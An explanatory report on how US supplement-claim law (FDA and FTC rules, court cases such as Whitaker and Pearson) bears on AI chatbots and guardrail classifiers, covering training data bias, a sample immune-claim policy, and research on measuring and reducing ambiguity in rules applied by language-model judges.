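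Suppose products on the market carry 1,000 claims, of which 800 are lawful, 100 are blatant disease claims and 100 are subtle ones. FDA objects to 40 of the blatant claims and 2 of the subtle ones, and the engineers label the other 958 as lawful. A model that learns this pattern perfectly will score blatant claims at 0.40, subtle ones at 0.02 and lawful ones at 0. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks nothing. A threshold of 0.1 stops every blatant claim but no subtle ones. In this example, a threshold of 0.01 would stop both kinds and pass every lawful claim, but no real model could estimate scores that precisely from two objections to subtle claims.

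Charles Elkan and Keith Noto proposed a correction for this kind of data in 2008. If every violation has the same chance of being caught, dividing the model's scores by that chance recovers the true probabilities. Here FDA catches 42 of the 200 disease claims, or 21 percent. Dividing by 0.21 raises the subtle claims' score to only about 0.10, when it should be 1, and gives the blatant claims an impossible score of about 1.9. The correction fails because FDA is far more likely to object to a blatant claim than to a subtle one, and adding more letters chosen in the same way would not fix this.

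The record is still useful if a team treats the letters as evidence about particular claims. For each objection, the team can record the exact statement, the date, FDA's reason and what else was on the label, and check whether the reason still holds under the current criteria. Warning letters need particular care because FDA often quotes several statements from one website, and some of them might be lawful alone. Claims that FDA expressly accepted in its notices are much safer as lawful examples than claims it never mentioned. People who know the rule have to classify the rest.

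### FDA's own classifier

FDA staff have built a classifier for supplement claims. They describe it in a poster, *Automating Active Surveillance of Online Health Fraud using Artificial Intelligence*, which gives their own views, not the agency's official position. The system collects product listings from Amazon, eBay and Walmart and filters out those that are not health supplements. One model scores the claims in each listing as problematic or not, and another searches for the names of banned or suspicious ingredients. A dashboard lists the results in an order meant to help reviewers find problematic products faster, and its sample screens cover 2020 to 2023. People then check the products and consider whether to build a case for an investigation.

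To see which words most affected the claims model's scores, the staff ran 5,000 problematic claims through it and calculated SHAP values, which divide a model's score among the words of a text by how much each contributed. Their chart shows the 20 entries with the largest average effect; some raised the score and others lowered it. Six of the 20 concern infection: "virus", "viruses", "epidemic" and forms of "infection". The list also includes "addiction", "injury", "energy", "endurance", "weight" and "healthy". "Prevent" is the only one of the statute's five verbs on the list.

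The absence of the other four verbs fits the earlier finding that a disease claim needs no particular verb. The prominence of "infection" may reflect the Covid-19 pandemic, when FDA wrote to many sellers of supposed remedies for the virus. If so, the model partly learned the agency's concerns in those years, and it might do well on virus claims but miss an implied claim about the prostate. The chart is not enough to test this, because it averages only over problematic claims and does not show how the same words affect the scores of lawful ones. "Infection" could be a good sign of a disease claim and still cause errors when it appears in a bibliography.

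Such a model can be useful to FDA even if its scores are rough. The agency has far more listings than reviewers, so a ranking helps if violations are more common near the top than in a random sample. When the model ranks a lawful product too high, a reviewer loses a few minutes. A guardrail classifier that makes the same mistake blocks a lawful answer, usually with nobody checking. The company running the classifier also has to choose a threshold for blocking, whereas FDA reviewers can start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time.

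Ranking can also make the training data more selective. If reviewers read only the top of the list and engineers retrain the model on their verdicts, the training data will contain more and more examples of violations the model already detects, and almost none of the subtle claims it ranks low. Reviewers can partly correct this by also reading a random sample of low-scoring texts. A company can randomly sample the replies its guardrail allows, too, although it may have to read a great many before it finds a violation.

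## Who is speaking: when the law applies to an AI's statement

The letters, audits and lawsuits in the enforcement record concern companies that sell products. AI systems also answer health questions for operators that sell no supplements, and the same sentence can have a different legal status depending on the operator. One example is the true sentence "Getting enough folic acid before and early in pregnancy lowers the risk of neural tube defects." Folic acid is a B vitamin, and neural tube defects are serious birth defects of the brain and spine, such as spina bifida.

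In *Food Labeling* (1993), a notice dated January 6, FDA declined to let product labels link folic acid to neural tube defects. Yet the US Public Health Service, of which FDA is a part, had just recommended 0.4 milligrams of folic acid a day for all women of childbearing age. A doctor could tell a patient that folic acid lowers the risk of these defects, but a vitamin company could not print that on a bottle. FDA later authorized the claim.

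### A supplement brand's chatbot

Suppose a company sells folic acid tablets on its website, and the site's chatbot gives a customer this sentence in reply. The reply may be labeling, which by law includes both the label itself and written material "accompanying" a product. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that leaflets can accompany a product even if the seller ships them separately, as long as the leaflets explain the product and belong to the same distribution program. The reply may also be evidence of intended use. In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), the saw palmetto case, the D.C. Circuit explained that claims by manufacturers and vendors show how they intend buyers to use a product.

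FDA's recent letters suggest that it would count a chatbot's replies as product claims. FDA's *Cerenovex* (2026) concluded that a probiotic was a drug based on statements about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease on a website that took orders for it. FDA's *Beyondlifestyle LLC Online Advisory Letter* told a seller to remove product claims, customer testimonials, metatags (words in a page's code that search engines read) and "anything else" that implied a use against disease. Since FDA counts even words hidden in a page's code, it is unlikely to ignore replies that customers can read.

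The brand may still use the folic acid sentence, although it names a disease, because FDA has authorized a health claim on the subject. The claim must meet certain conditions, such as not implying that folate intake is the only recognized risk factor for neural tube defects. A chatbot that writes each reply from scratch may fail to meet one of them, so it is safer for the brand to have it insert approved wording. A filter that blocked every sentence linking a nutrient to a disease would block the approved wording too.

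It is less clear whether a company intends a sentence that nobody there wrote. FDA judges intent objectively, from a company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of sale. A company that had instructed its chatbot to avoid disease claims could argue that one stray reply is not evidence of its intent. That argument would be much weaker if the company's logs contained the same reply hundreds of times.

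The duties that come with structure/function claims also fit chatbots badly. If replies are labeling and a chatbot rewords "folic acid supports healthy cell growth" in every conversation, each version is arguably a new statement. The firm would then have to notify FDA of each version and include the disclaimer in each reply. FDA does not appear to have addressed this.

No regulator appears to have acted against a company over a supplement chatbot's statements. The nearest cases concern other uses of AI. According to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026), an April letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, was the fourth in which FDA mentioned AI, but the company had used AI for compliance work. AGG's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, a law firm's commentary, describes an August 2025 letter in which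 FDA objected to a company's promotional claims about its AI health software, not to the software's output.

### Publications that are not labeling

A brand might prefer its chatbot to pass on research instead of making claims. Section 403B of the Act, which Congress added in 1994 as part of DSHEA, permits this within limits. Under the U.S. Code's *Dietary supplement labeling exemptions*, an article, book chapter or official abstract used in selling a supplement is not labeling if the seller reprints it in its entirety and meets five conditions:

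- The publication is not false or misleading.
- It does not promote a particular manufacturer or brand.
- The seller presents it, alone or with other items, so as to give a balanced view of the science.
- In a shop, it is physically separate from the supplements.
- Nothing is attached to it, by sticker or otherwise.

In court, the government must prove that the publication is false or misleading. Nutraceuticals World's *Using Publications To Promote The Sale Of Dietary Supplements* (2000) calls this the "reading room exception" and says it lets sellers promote uses against disease that they could not print on a label.

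A chatbot's own summary of an article almost certainly falls outside the exemption, because it is not a reprint and an abstract qualifies only if the article's author or editors wrote it. The chatbot could offer the complete article instead. If it added "our tablets contain the dose used in this study", it would be promoting a brand and might also be attaching information to the article. It is also unclear whether a website counts as an "establishment", where the seller must keep publications and products apart.

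Sellers have found the exemption hard to use. Emord & Associates, the law firm that represented the sellers in *Pearson* and *Whitaker*, argues that FDA has made it useless to the industry. The firm is not neutral, but Citeline's *Warnings Note Disease Treatment Studies Placed Too Close To Supplements* reports warning letters to marketers who had directed customers to studies testing omega-3, ginkgo and other ingredients against diseases. Directing customers to a study does not by itself meet the five conditions, so those letters may be consistent with the exemption. They do show that citing a source is not enough to keep a brand's chatbot from making a disease claim.

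### A marketplace's shopping assistant

An online marketplace that stocks fifty brands of folic acid has little reason to favor one, but its shopping assistant still helps sell the tablets. FDA can consider a vendor's claims as well as a manufacturer's, so a marketplace that sells its own stock is in much the same position as the brand. If independent sellers use the site, it is harder to tell whose intent the assistant's statements reflect, and the tablets' manufacturer may never have seen those statements.

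The marketplace also has to consider advertising law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. In 2022, FTC staff issued nonbinding guidance on health products, drawing on more than 200 cases since 1998. They treat digital content as advertising and note that the agency has acted against retailers and distributors as well as manufacturers.

The FTC applies the same test to structure/function claims, health claims and drug claims. It asks what reasonable consumers take the whole advertisement to mean, and whether the advertiser has evidence for every reasonable meaning. FDA instead considers the seller's intent. The folic acid sentence is likely to satisfy both tests if it follows the authorized claim, because the FTC presumes that health claims meeting FDA's standard of significant scientific agreement have adequate support.

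"Supports heart health" is riskier under the FTC's test than under FDA's. If buyers take it to promise a lower risk of heart attack, as many did in the surveys by Assadourian and colleagues, the FTC may want evidence that the product does so. The mandatory FDA disclaimer would not help much, since the FTC's staff say it cannot cure an otherwise deceptive advertisement. A classifier trained on FDA's categories can therefore approve a sentence that still exposes the marketplace to FTC action.

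Shopping assistants often answer a general question and then show products. The FTC gives a similar example, in which an independent author publishes *The Miracle Cancer Cure*, a book about an herb that mentions no brand. The FTC does not regulate the book, but a company that sells the herb and quotes the title in its marketing has to substantiate the claim. The same is true if the company links to a page that links to the book. By analogy, a marketplace assistant can explain what folic acid does, but the same paragraph above a row of "buy" buttons begins to look like advertising for the tablets. Nobody has settled how close the buttons must be for the paragraph to count as advertising.

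The marketplace may have a defense that the brand lacks. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content that others provide, such as a seller's product description. Whether it protects text that the marketplace's own model writes from those descriptions is disputed.

### Why the government may restrict a true sentence

A seller may object that the government should not penalize true statements. Courts judge restrictions on commercial speech by a test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The First Amendment does not protect advertising that misleads or promotes something illegal. The government may restrict other commercial speech only to advance a substantial interest, and no more than that interest requires.

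In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), supplement sellers wanted to make four health claims, one of which was that 0.8 milligrams of folic acid in a supplement reduces the risk of neural tube defects more effectively than a lower amount in food. FDA had rejected disclaimers because it doubted that consumers could tell preliminary claims from established ones. The D.C. Circuit sided with the sellers on disclaimers but left the exact wording to FDA, as Gilhooley notes in *The Impact and Limits of the Constitutional Deregulation of Health Claims*. It mattered that nobody had argued that the products were dangerous. When the government later complained that the judges had overlooked its safety concerns, the court replied that the government had not claimed these supplements threatened anyone's health.

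After further litigation, a district court ordered FDA to draft "short, succinct, and accurate" disclaimers for the folic acid claim, according to FDA's *Letter Regarding a Health Claim for Folic Acid And Neural Tube Defects*. Citeline reports that the agency's wording began "FDA does not endorse this claim" and added that health authorities recommend 0.4 milligrams a day from fortified foods, supplements or both. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, had argued that such disclaimers confuse people. The FTC's guidance supports this argument somewhat, since its staff warn that consumers tend to read words like "promising" and "preliminary" as praise.

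In *Whitaker*, the sellers argued that the First Amendment also protected a true claim to relieve the symptoms of an existing disease. FDA's reply was, in effect, that no disclaimer can replace drug approval. If products with treatment claims could be sold as supplements, the agency argued, the protections of the approval system would be undermined and companies would have less reason to pay for research. People with urinary symptoms might also put off seeing a doctor who could find prostate cancer. The D.C. Circuit was lukewarm about FDA's reasons for its reading of the statute ("None of these is a knock-down argument") but ruled for the agency on the constitutional question as follows:

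1. The government may require testing before anyone sells a drug, which the sellers did not dispute.
2. Whether a product is a drug depends on its intended use.
3. The seller's claims are evidence of that use.
4. The First Amendment allows the government to use speech as evidence of intent, as it does when a defendant's words show why he chose his victim.
5. FDA may therefore use the label to show that the sale would be the sale of an unapproved drug.

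On this reasoning, the law penalizes the sale, and the statement only shows what kind of sale it is. A disclaimer about weak evidence is irrelevant because the product lacks approval. FDA had made a related point in its January 2000 notice, saying that the law does not ultimately keep information about disease uses from consumers but requires the agency to review it first.

The argument may be too neat. For a harmless herb, the claim may be the only difference between a legal sale and an illegal one, so in practice the seller is penalized for the words. The same reasoning could have justified FDA's refusals in *Pearson*, where an unauthorized claim also made the sale unlawful. The two decisions are compatible only if treating a disease differs enough from reducing the risk of one. The court thought it does, and remarked that dawn and dusk do not make it absurd to distinguish day from night.

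### A general assistant with nothing to sell

The argument in *Whitaker* applies only to sellers and those who act for them. Suppose a general-purpose assistant, whose operator sells no health products, tells a user that folic acid lowers the risk of neural tube defects. Its reply accompanies no product and is not evidence of any tablet maker's intent. It most resembles the independent book in the FTC's example. The government could not rely on *Central Hudson* either, because that test is for commercial speech and courts review restrictions on other speech more strictly.

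This holds even for statements a seller could not legally make. The assistant may tell a user that St. John's wort has eased mild depression in some trials and that it interferes with many prescription drugs. If a seller printed the first claim on a bottle, the law would treat the herb as a drug.

Courts have not settled how far an AI system's output counts as protected speech, or whose speech it is. An operator may also face ordinary claims of negligence or deception if a wrong answer hurts someone. The operator's position changes if it takes money from sellers. In an example from the FTC's staff, a marketer pays a blogger to review its supplement, the blogger writes that it cures acid reflux, and the marketer is liable although it never made that claim itself. A supplement company that paid for mentions in an assistant's answers could expect similar treatment.

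### A health app that interprets the user's data

An app that interprets a user's own measurements may be regulated as a medical device, because that interpretation is what the app provides. The Act's definition of a device, like its definition of a drug, depends on intended use. Since 2016, the device definition has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

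FDA and WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, disagreed over this boundary. The band's Blood Pressure Insights feature gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, and WHOOP considered it a wellness feature. In a warning letter of July 14, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), FDA answered that a blood-pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of how the company described it. FDA pointed to the green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range, and to people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension despite WHOOP's disclaimers. It worried that a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment. The reasoning resembles FDA's view that "lowers cholesterol" implies a disease no matter how a seller qualifies it.

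WHOOP refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on January 6, FDA accepted that a non-invasive product may estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes if it meets certain conditions. For example, the product must not guide medical decisions, and values that look like clinical ones must be validated. The law firm Covington called this a "notable course correction" in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). When FDA closed the case on June 17, Krueger (2026), in *WHOOP, Inc*, cited the new guidance and the company's changes to the feature and its labeling. Although the statute had not changed, a policy that treated every blood-pressure estimate as a violation would have been out of date within six months.

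Parts of the guidance are written much like classifier rules. An app may suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading is outside the wellness range, but the notification may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include clinical thresholds, recommend treatment or become an ongoing alert for managing a disease. The app may say "Your reading is outside your usual range, and you may want to talk to a doctor," but not "Your reading suggests hypertension," because that names a disease.

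Other parts of the guidance would mislead a classifier that read each sentence in isolation. The guidance excludes products whose labeling or interface refers to specific diseases, yet it accepts the claim that a product promotes physical activity, which "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure". The exclusion follows a passage about products that report bodily measurements, and it makes sense only if FDA meant it for those products. Under supplement law, a claim to reduce the risk of a disease needs FDA's authorization. The guidance does not apply to supplements, so a company that sells both an app and tablets cannot rely on it to make the same claim on the bottle. Some supplement brands are moving into wearables, and Stern (2026), in *Q&A*, describes the new rules they face.

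The folic acid sentence is probably harmless in an app's library of articles, where every user sees the same text. It is harder to classify when the app shows it to a user because she has logged that she is trying to conceive. FDA's guidance covers healthy choices that may reduce the risk of "certain chronic diseases or conditions", and a birth defect in a future child fits that phrase poorly. If the app reads her blood test, tells her she has a deficiency and recommends a dose, it is diagnosing and treating. The same question arises when a user pastes a laboratory report into a general assistant, although its operator may never have intended that use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products and that questions remain about generative AI.

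### Therapy in Illinois

States can regulate the service as well as the product. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The law took effect on August 1, 2025, according to the bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling and record-keeping but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients therapeutically.

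The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. Supplement law distinguishes supporting normal function from treating disease, but "improve" is broad enough to cover much of both. For example, FDA accepts "manage stress" as a wellness claim, yet an app that manages stress may well improve someone's mental health. The Act exempts self-help and educational materials that are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy", so whether it applies depends a good deal on how the operator presents its product.

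The Act does not apply to the folic acid sentence. It might apply to a reassuring reply if the user next writes that she is eight weeks pregnant, took no folic acid and cannot stop panicking. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes reassurance in response to distress, when it is given in a clinical or professional setting and is meant to address a mental health concern. It is unclear whether a health app is such a setting, and a classifier given only the reply cannot determine whether the reply was made in one.

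### One brand's filter

Loop Health's *Luna AI Guardrails* describes the filter for Luna, an assistant that answers questions about supplements and peptides (short chains of amino acids, some of them prescription drugs). After Luna generates a reply, three sets of checks run in parallel. The first covers regulatory claims, private health information, clinical advice and the brand's tone. The second covers business matters such as competitors and prices. The third covers doses, drug interactions and the user's medical conditions. The filter receives both the user's message and the reply, so it has some of the context needed to apply supplement law.

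Each violation is rated "info", "warning" or "critical". The system logs info violations, flags warnings and escalates critical violations to staff. A reply passes if it has no critical violation. The documentation mentions blocking as a possible action but does not assign it to any rating.

The documented FDA checks look for five things: "FDA approved for", "cures" followed by a condition, "guaranteed to", prescribing and diagnosing. The working lists may be longer, but the documented checks would miss "prevents spina bifida" and "maintains healthy lungs in smokers". They would also catch some true statements, because the filter treats "FDA approved for" as a false claim of approval. For example, FDA has approved semaglutide, which is in the filter's own dosage table, for type 2 diabetes. The table also gives 2.4 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of semaglutide, although patients inject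 that amount once a week, so a reply recommending it every day would not exceed the limit.

### The brand's policy in a general assistant

Many of these rules make sense for a brand. A company has good reason to keep its assistant from discussing competitors' products, and a cautious company might also forbid it from linking any nutrient to any disease. The assistant could then no longer make the authorized folic acid claim, but customers could find the same information elsewhere.

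In a general assistant, the same policy would block many statements that no law forbids. The assistant could not explain that insulin treats diabetes or compare the prices of two generic drugs. A simple pattern match on "cure" would block "No, vitamin C does not prevent or cure cancer", an answer a worried user needs. The policy would also block the folic acid sentence. Someone planning a pregnancy may then learn of the advice too late to use it, because the neural tube closes about four weeks after conception, often before a woman knows she is pregnant.

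The following verdicts are ones that each operator could defend under current US law:

| Sentence | Brand's chatbot | Marketplace's assistant | General assistant | Health app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Getting enough folic acid before and early in pregnancy lowers the risk of neural tube defects" | Allow, in the authorized wording | Allow, in the authorized wording if products appear nearby | Allow | Allow in an article; doubtful as a comment on the user's data |
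| "0.8 mg of folic acid in a supplement works better than a lower amount in food" | Allow only with FDA's disclaimer | Allow only with FDA's disclaimer if products appear nearby | Allow, with an account of the evidence | Doubtful if the app uses it to recommend a dose |
| "St. John's wort can ease mild depression" | Block | Block if the product appears nearby | Allow, with a warning about drug interactions | Block if the app offers it as treatment for the user |
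| "Your folate is low, so you probably have anemia" | Block | Block | Doubtful | Block, unless FDA has authorized the app for diagnosis |

A general assistant's policy would also fail in a supplement shop. It would allow the sentence about St. John's wort next to a bottle of it, which would give FDA evidence of the product's intended use. A classifier that serves several operators therefore needs input identifying the operator and indicating whether a product is on the screen.

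## Writing the specification

A supplement brand's filter and a general assistant's filter need different instructions. The person writing them may know how FDA has classified a wording, where the reply will appear and how cautious the company wants to be, but the classifier has only the text and context it is given. If the instructions leave a question open, the model's answer depends on patterns from its training, and another model may give a different answer.

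### One speed limit, fifty-two programs

Even a law that consists of a single number leaves room for interpretation. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that compared the speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

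The programmers agreed on the facts because they all had the same data, but they had to answer questions that rarely arise when police officers enforce the law by hand. A car that speeds for a minute produces a long run of readings above the limit, and they had to decide whether to count that as one offense or many. They also had to decide whether to allow a tolerance, as officers usually do. Even with its cruise control set at the limit, the test car exceeded it on hills.

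Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report from the meeting where the team presented its work, describes this as a choice between the letter of the law and its intent. Only one of the programmers would have agreed to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and only if she could write in an exception for herself.

The programmers were computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Some worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. The researchers recommended drafting such a specification and testing it rigorously, because a program otherwise enforces its programmer's assumptions. They also wanted someone with authority over the rules to make the decisions. In a supplement company, the legal staff should therefore decide what counts as a disease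 claim, not the engineer who writes the prompt.

Laws with far higher stakes have similar gaps. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies different readings of Italy's electoral law to the 2022 election results and finds that the choice of counting algorithm changes who wins some seats. *Code-ifying the Law*, by Escher, Bilik and colleagues, links cases of children losing their healthcare and innocent people facing fraud charges to flawed translations of law into software.

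### What a specification contains

A usable specification starts by defining which texts it covers and whether the classifier judges each sentence or the whole reply. FDA reads a product's name and its claims together, as it did with "pain free", so a policy on supplement claims should cover the whole reply and the product's name.

Definitions replace words that people interpret differently. "Intended to prevent disease" is a poor instruction because the classifier cannot observe the seller's intent. It can check whether a reply describes an effect on an infection or singles out people at risk of a disease, so the definition should refer to features like these.

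The specification must also list the context the classifier will receive and explain how to use it. For example, a classifier that never receives the page layout can't reliably apply FDA's rule on cited titles, even if the policy includes it.

Exceptions cover lawful statements that look like violations. For supplements, these include the mandatory disclaimer, authorized health claims, and claims about deficiency diseases such as scurvy. A policy should also exempt denials, so the assistant can tell a customer that a product does not cure anything.

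Examples work best in pairs that are as alike as possible but have opposite verdicts. "Supports immune health" and "supports immune health during the cold and flu season" differ only in the reference to illness, so a reader can tell that this reference changes the verdict. "Supports the immune system" and "cures every infection" are a less useful pair because they differ in almost every word, and a reader can't tell which difference matters.

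Finally, a default sets the verdict when nothing else in the policy does. The right default depends on the operator. A brand that risks a warning letter might have its assistant reword a doubtful reply, while the operator of a general assistant with nothing to sell might allow it unchanged.

### A policy for immune-support claims

The following policy is for an American supplement brand's shopping assistant. It uses FDA's test, under which an immune claim is a disease claim if its wording refers only to the immune system's role in fighting disease.

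| Part | Text of the policy |
|---|---|
| Scope | Judge each complete reply that mentions immunity, infection or an infectious disease in connection with a product or ingredient we sell. |
| Context | You will receive the product's name, the customer's last message and the draft reply. |
| Definition | An infectious disease is any illness that a germ causes, such as a cold or flu, whether or not the reply names it. |
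| Block | Claims that a product or ingredient prevents, treats or shortens an infectious disease, or helps the body fight germs. |
| Allow | Claims that a product or ingredient supports or maintains the immune system as a whole. |
| Exceptions | Allow the mandatory disclaimer, and statements that a product does not prevent or treat a disease. |
| Paired examples | Allow "Zinc supports the immune system"; block "Zinc supports the body's antiviral capabilities". Allow "Vitamin C supports immune health"; block "Vitamin C supports immune health during the cold and flu season". |
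| Default | If nothing above settles the verdict, return the reply to the assistant for rewording. |

Applied literally to five replies, the policy gives these verdicts:

| Reply | Verdict | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| "These tablets support a healthy immune system." | Allow | Yes |
| "Elderberry helps your body fight off whatever is going around the office." | Block | Yes, although the reply names no disease |
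| "No, vitamin C will not keep you from catching a cold." | Allow | Yes, under the exception for denials |
| "This blend maintains natural killer cell function." | Reword | Defensible, since these cells are known mainly for fighting disease but the inspector general's staff accepted a similar claim |
| "Yes, it supports your immune system", to a customer who asked whether the product would keep her from getting flu | Allow | No |

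The last verdict is wrong because the customer will take the reply as a promise of protection against flu. FDA considers context, so it would probably read the reply the same way. The classifier received the customer's question, but the policy had no instructions for using it, and the reply closely matched wording on the "allow" line.

The revision adds an instruction under "Context": "Read the reply as an answer to the customer's message. If the customer asks whether a product prevents or treats a disease, block any reply that answers yes, or that offers an immunity claim in place of an answer." It also adds two replies to the flu question. The policy now blocks "Yes, it supports your immune system" and allows "No, it isn't meant to prevent flu. It supports the immune system in general." The other four verdicts stay the same, as long as the tablets reply doesn't answer a question about a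 disease.

The revised text can still miss a disease claim that depends on earlier messages. A customer may ask about flu, get an answer, and then write, "Which one do you recommend?" If the assistant replies, "The zinc, because it supports your immune system," the last message the classifier receives doesn't mention flu. Sending the classifier the whole conversation would supply that context, but the policy would then have to specify how long a question about flu affects later replies. Otherwise, one mention of flu could block every immunity claim for the rest of the conversation.

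### Measuring how far a rule leaves readers free to disagree

Trying out sentences by hand finds only the problems that the writer thinks of. He and colleagues developed a way to use a panel of language models to search for ambiguous rules. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic had published for its Claude models in 2023 and reworded each as a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models (two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama) then judged whether chatbot replies in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, complied with each rule. The researchers used 1,000 conversations to find the most disputed rules and 5,000 to study those rules further.

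They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and highest when they split evenly. If a share *p* of the judges finds that a reply complies, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

With five judges, a unanimous verdict has an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97. The rule's score is the average entropy over many conversations.

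For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The disagreement rate exceeded 85 percent for two rules, one requiring replies to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment and the other requiring them to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These figures sound worse than they are, because a single dissenter counts as disagreement. If five judges each depart from the right verdict 13 percent of the time, independently of one another, they will fail to agree unanimously on about half of all cases. The two worst rules probably also do badly because they don't state when they apply. For example, a reply to a request for spreadsheet help has no occasion to recognize a right to equality, so one reader could conclude that it breaks the rule and another that the rule doesn't apply.

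The models also differed in how broadly they interpreted a rule. He and colleagues had each model apply the rules narrowly, by their text, and broadly, by their purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts on a conversation, they checked which one matched the verdict the model gave without either instruction. On average, all five models favored the broad reading, but this varied by rule. Most applied a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly, while the broad reading dominated for a rule on minimizing existential risks. A company that wants its immune policy applied literally should therefore include that instruction, since a broad reading of "helps the body fight germs" could cover any claim about immunity.

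Such instructions do help. He and colleagues tested 12 interpretive strategies, adapted from those judges use on statutes, on the five most disputed rules. For all five, entropy was highest or nearly highest without a strategy. Many strategies helped with the rule "minimize assumptions about the user", but few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

However, the paper's theoretical argument for this is too strong. A smaller set of permitted readings can produce more disagreement, which the argument rules out. If 11 of 12 readings give the same verdict, the entropy is about 0.41 bits, and keeping only the dissenting reading and one of the others raises it to 1 bit. To reduce disagreement, an instruction has to select readings that agree with one another.

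Rewriting the rules had a more dramatic effect. In this experiment a single Qwen model applied all 12 strategies and so stood in for 12 readers. The researchers chose the five rules on which these readings differed most, and a smaller model proposed new wordings. In one method, the smaller model saw three disputed conversations and wrote ten revisions per round, of which the researchers' program kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for wordings that increased agreement and stayed close to the original text. The best revisions scored as follows on the 5,000 conversations, which neither method had used:

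| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
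| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A reply about a spreadsheet does nothing to oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it met the original rule. It clearly meets the revised rule, because it doesn't condone torture. Like a default, the new wording settles how to judge a reply that never mentions the subject.

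Seven people compared the selected revisions with the original rules, and most found no substantial change in meaning. Their check matters because agreement alone is easy to achieve, and even a policy that blocked every reply would have an entropy of zero. The reward for staying close to the original is only a partial safeguard because it counts changed characters, and adding "not" can reverse a rule while changing very few. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the meaning the rule's author intended.

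A company could use the same measure on its immune policy by running several models over a few hundred replies and having a lawyer read the ones on which the models disagree. This would probably turn up the claim about natural killer cells. But entropy can reveal ambiguity in a policy, not errors in a clear one, so this method might well miss the reply to the customer who asked about flu. Every model could follow the "allow" line and return the same wrong verdict.

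### Training a classifier to follow the text

Rewriting a policy helps little if the classifier doesn't follow the new wording. A classifier trained on labeled examples needs new labels and retraining whenever the policy changes. A classifier that takes the policy as input each time it runs needs neither, but it has to follow that policy rather than a general notion of what is harmful.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) address this problem by training a model on contradictory policies. They wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech and drug sales, and then made versions that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made small changes, such as removing one group from the list that a hate-speech policy protects. The same text could therefore violate one policy and be acceptable under another. Relying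 on a general impression would produce wrong answers on many of these examples, so the model had to use the policy's wording.

This works only if each policy settles its own cases. Chakrabarti and Willner's team looked for unclear passages as follows:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An automated labeling tool applies both versions to the same texts.
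3. People review only the texts on which the two versions lead to different verdicts.
4. They revise the policy to remove the cause, and repeat the process until the two sets of verdicts agree closely enough.

The required agreement was an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are violations) with recall (the share of violations the classifier flags), and a perfect score is 1. This test finds passages whose effect depends on incidental wording. It is weaker evidence that people would agree, because the same tool applied both versions and could make the same mistake on both.

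The resulting model has 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card, and returns one of two verdicts. On policies and texts kept out of training, it reached an F1 score of 0.91 for hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Its lowest score was 0.73, for harassment, where GPT-4o scored 0.30. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether harassment is inherently harder to classify or their data were inconsistent.

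Each of their policies contains a definition, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and borderline examples. They deliberately left out any criterion that requires outside information, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Supplement law depends on both, so it cannot go into such a policy unchanged. Evidence for a claim needs a separate check, but the policy can include medical facts. For example, a line explaining that urine flow normally declines in men over 50 would help a classifier recognize an implied claim about the prostate.

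A binary verdict also can't mark a reply as doubtful, but a company can work around this by running a strict and a lenient version of its policy. The system sends replies that pass both versions and blocks those that fail both. If a reply fails only the strict version, the system has it reworded or refers it to a person.

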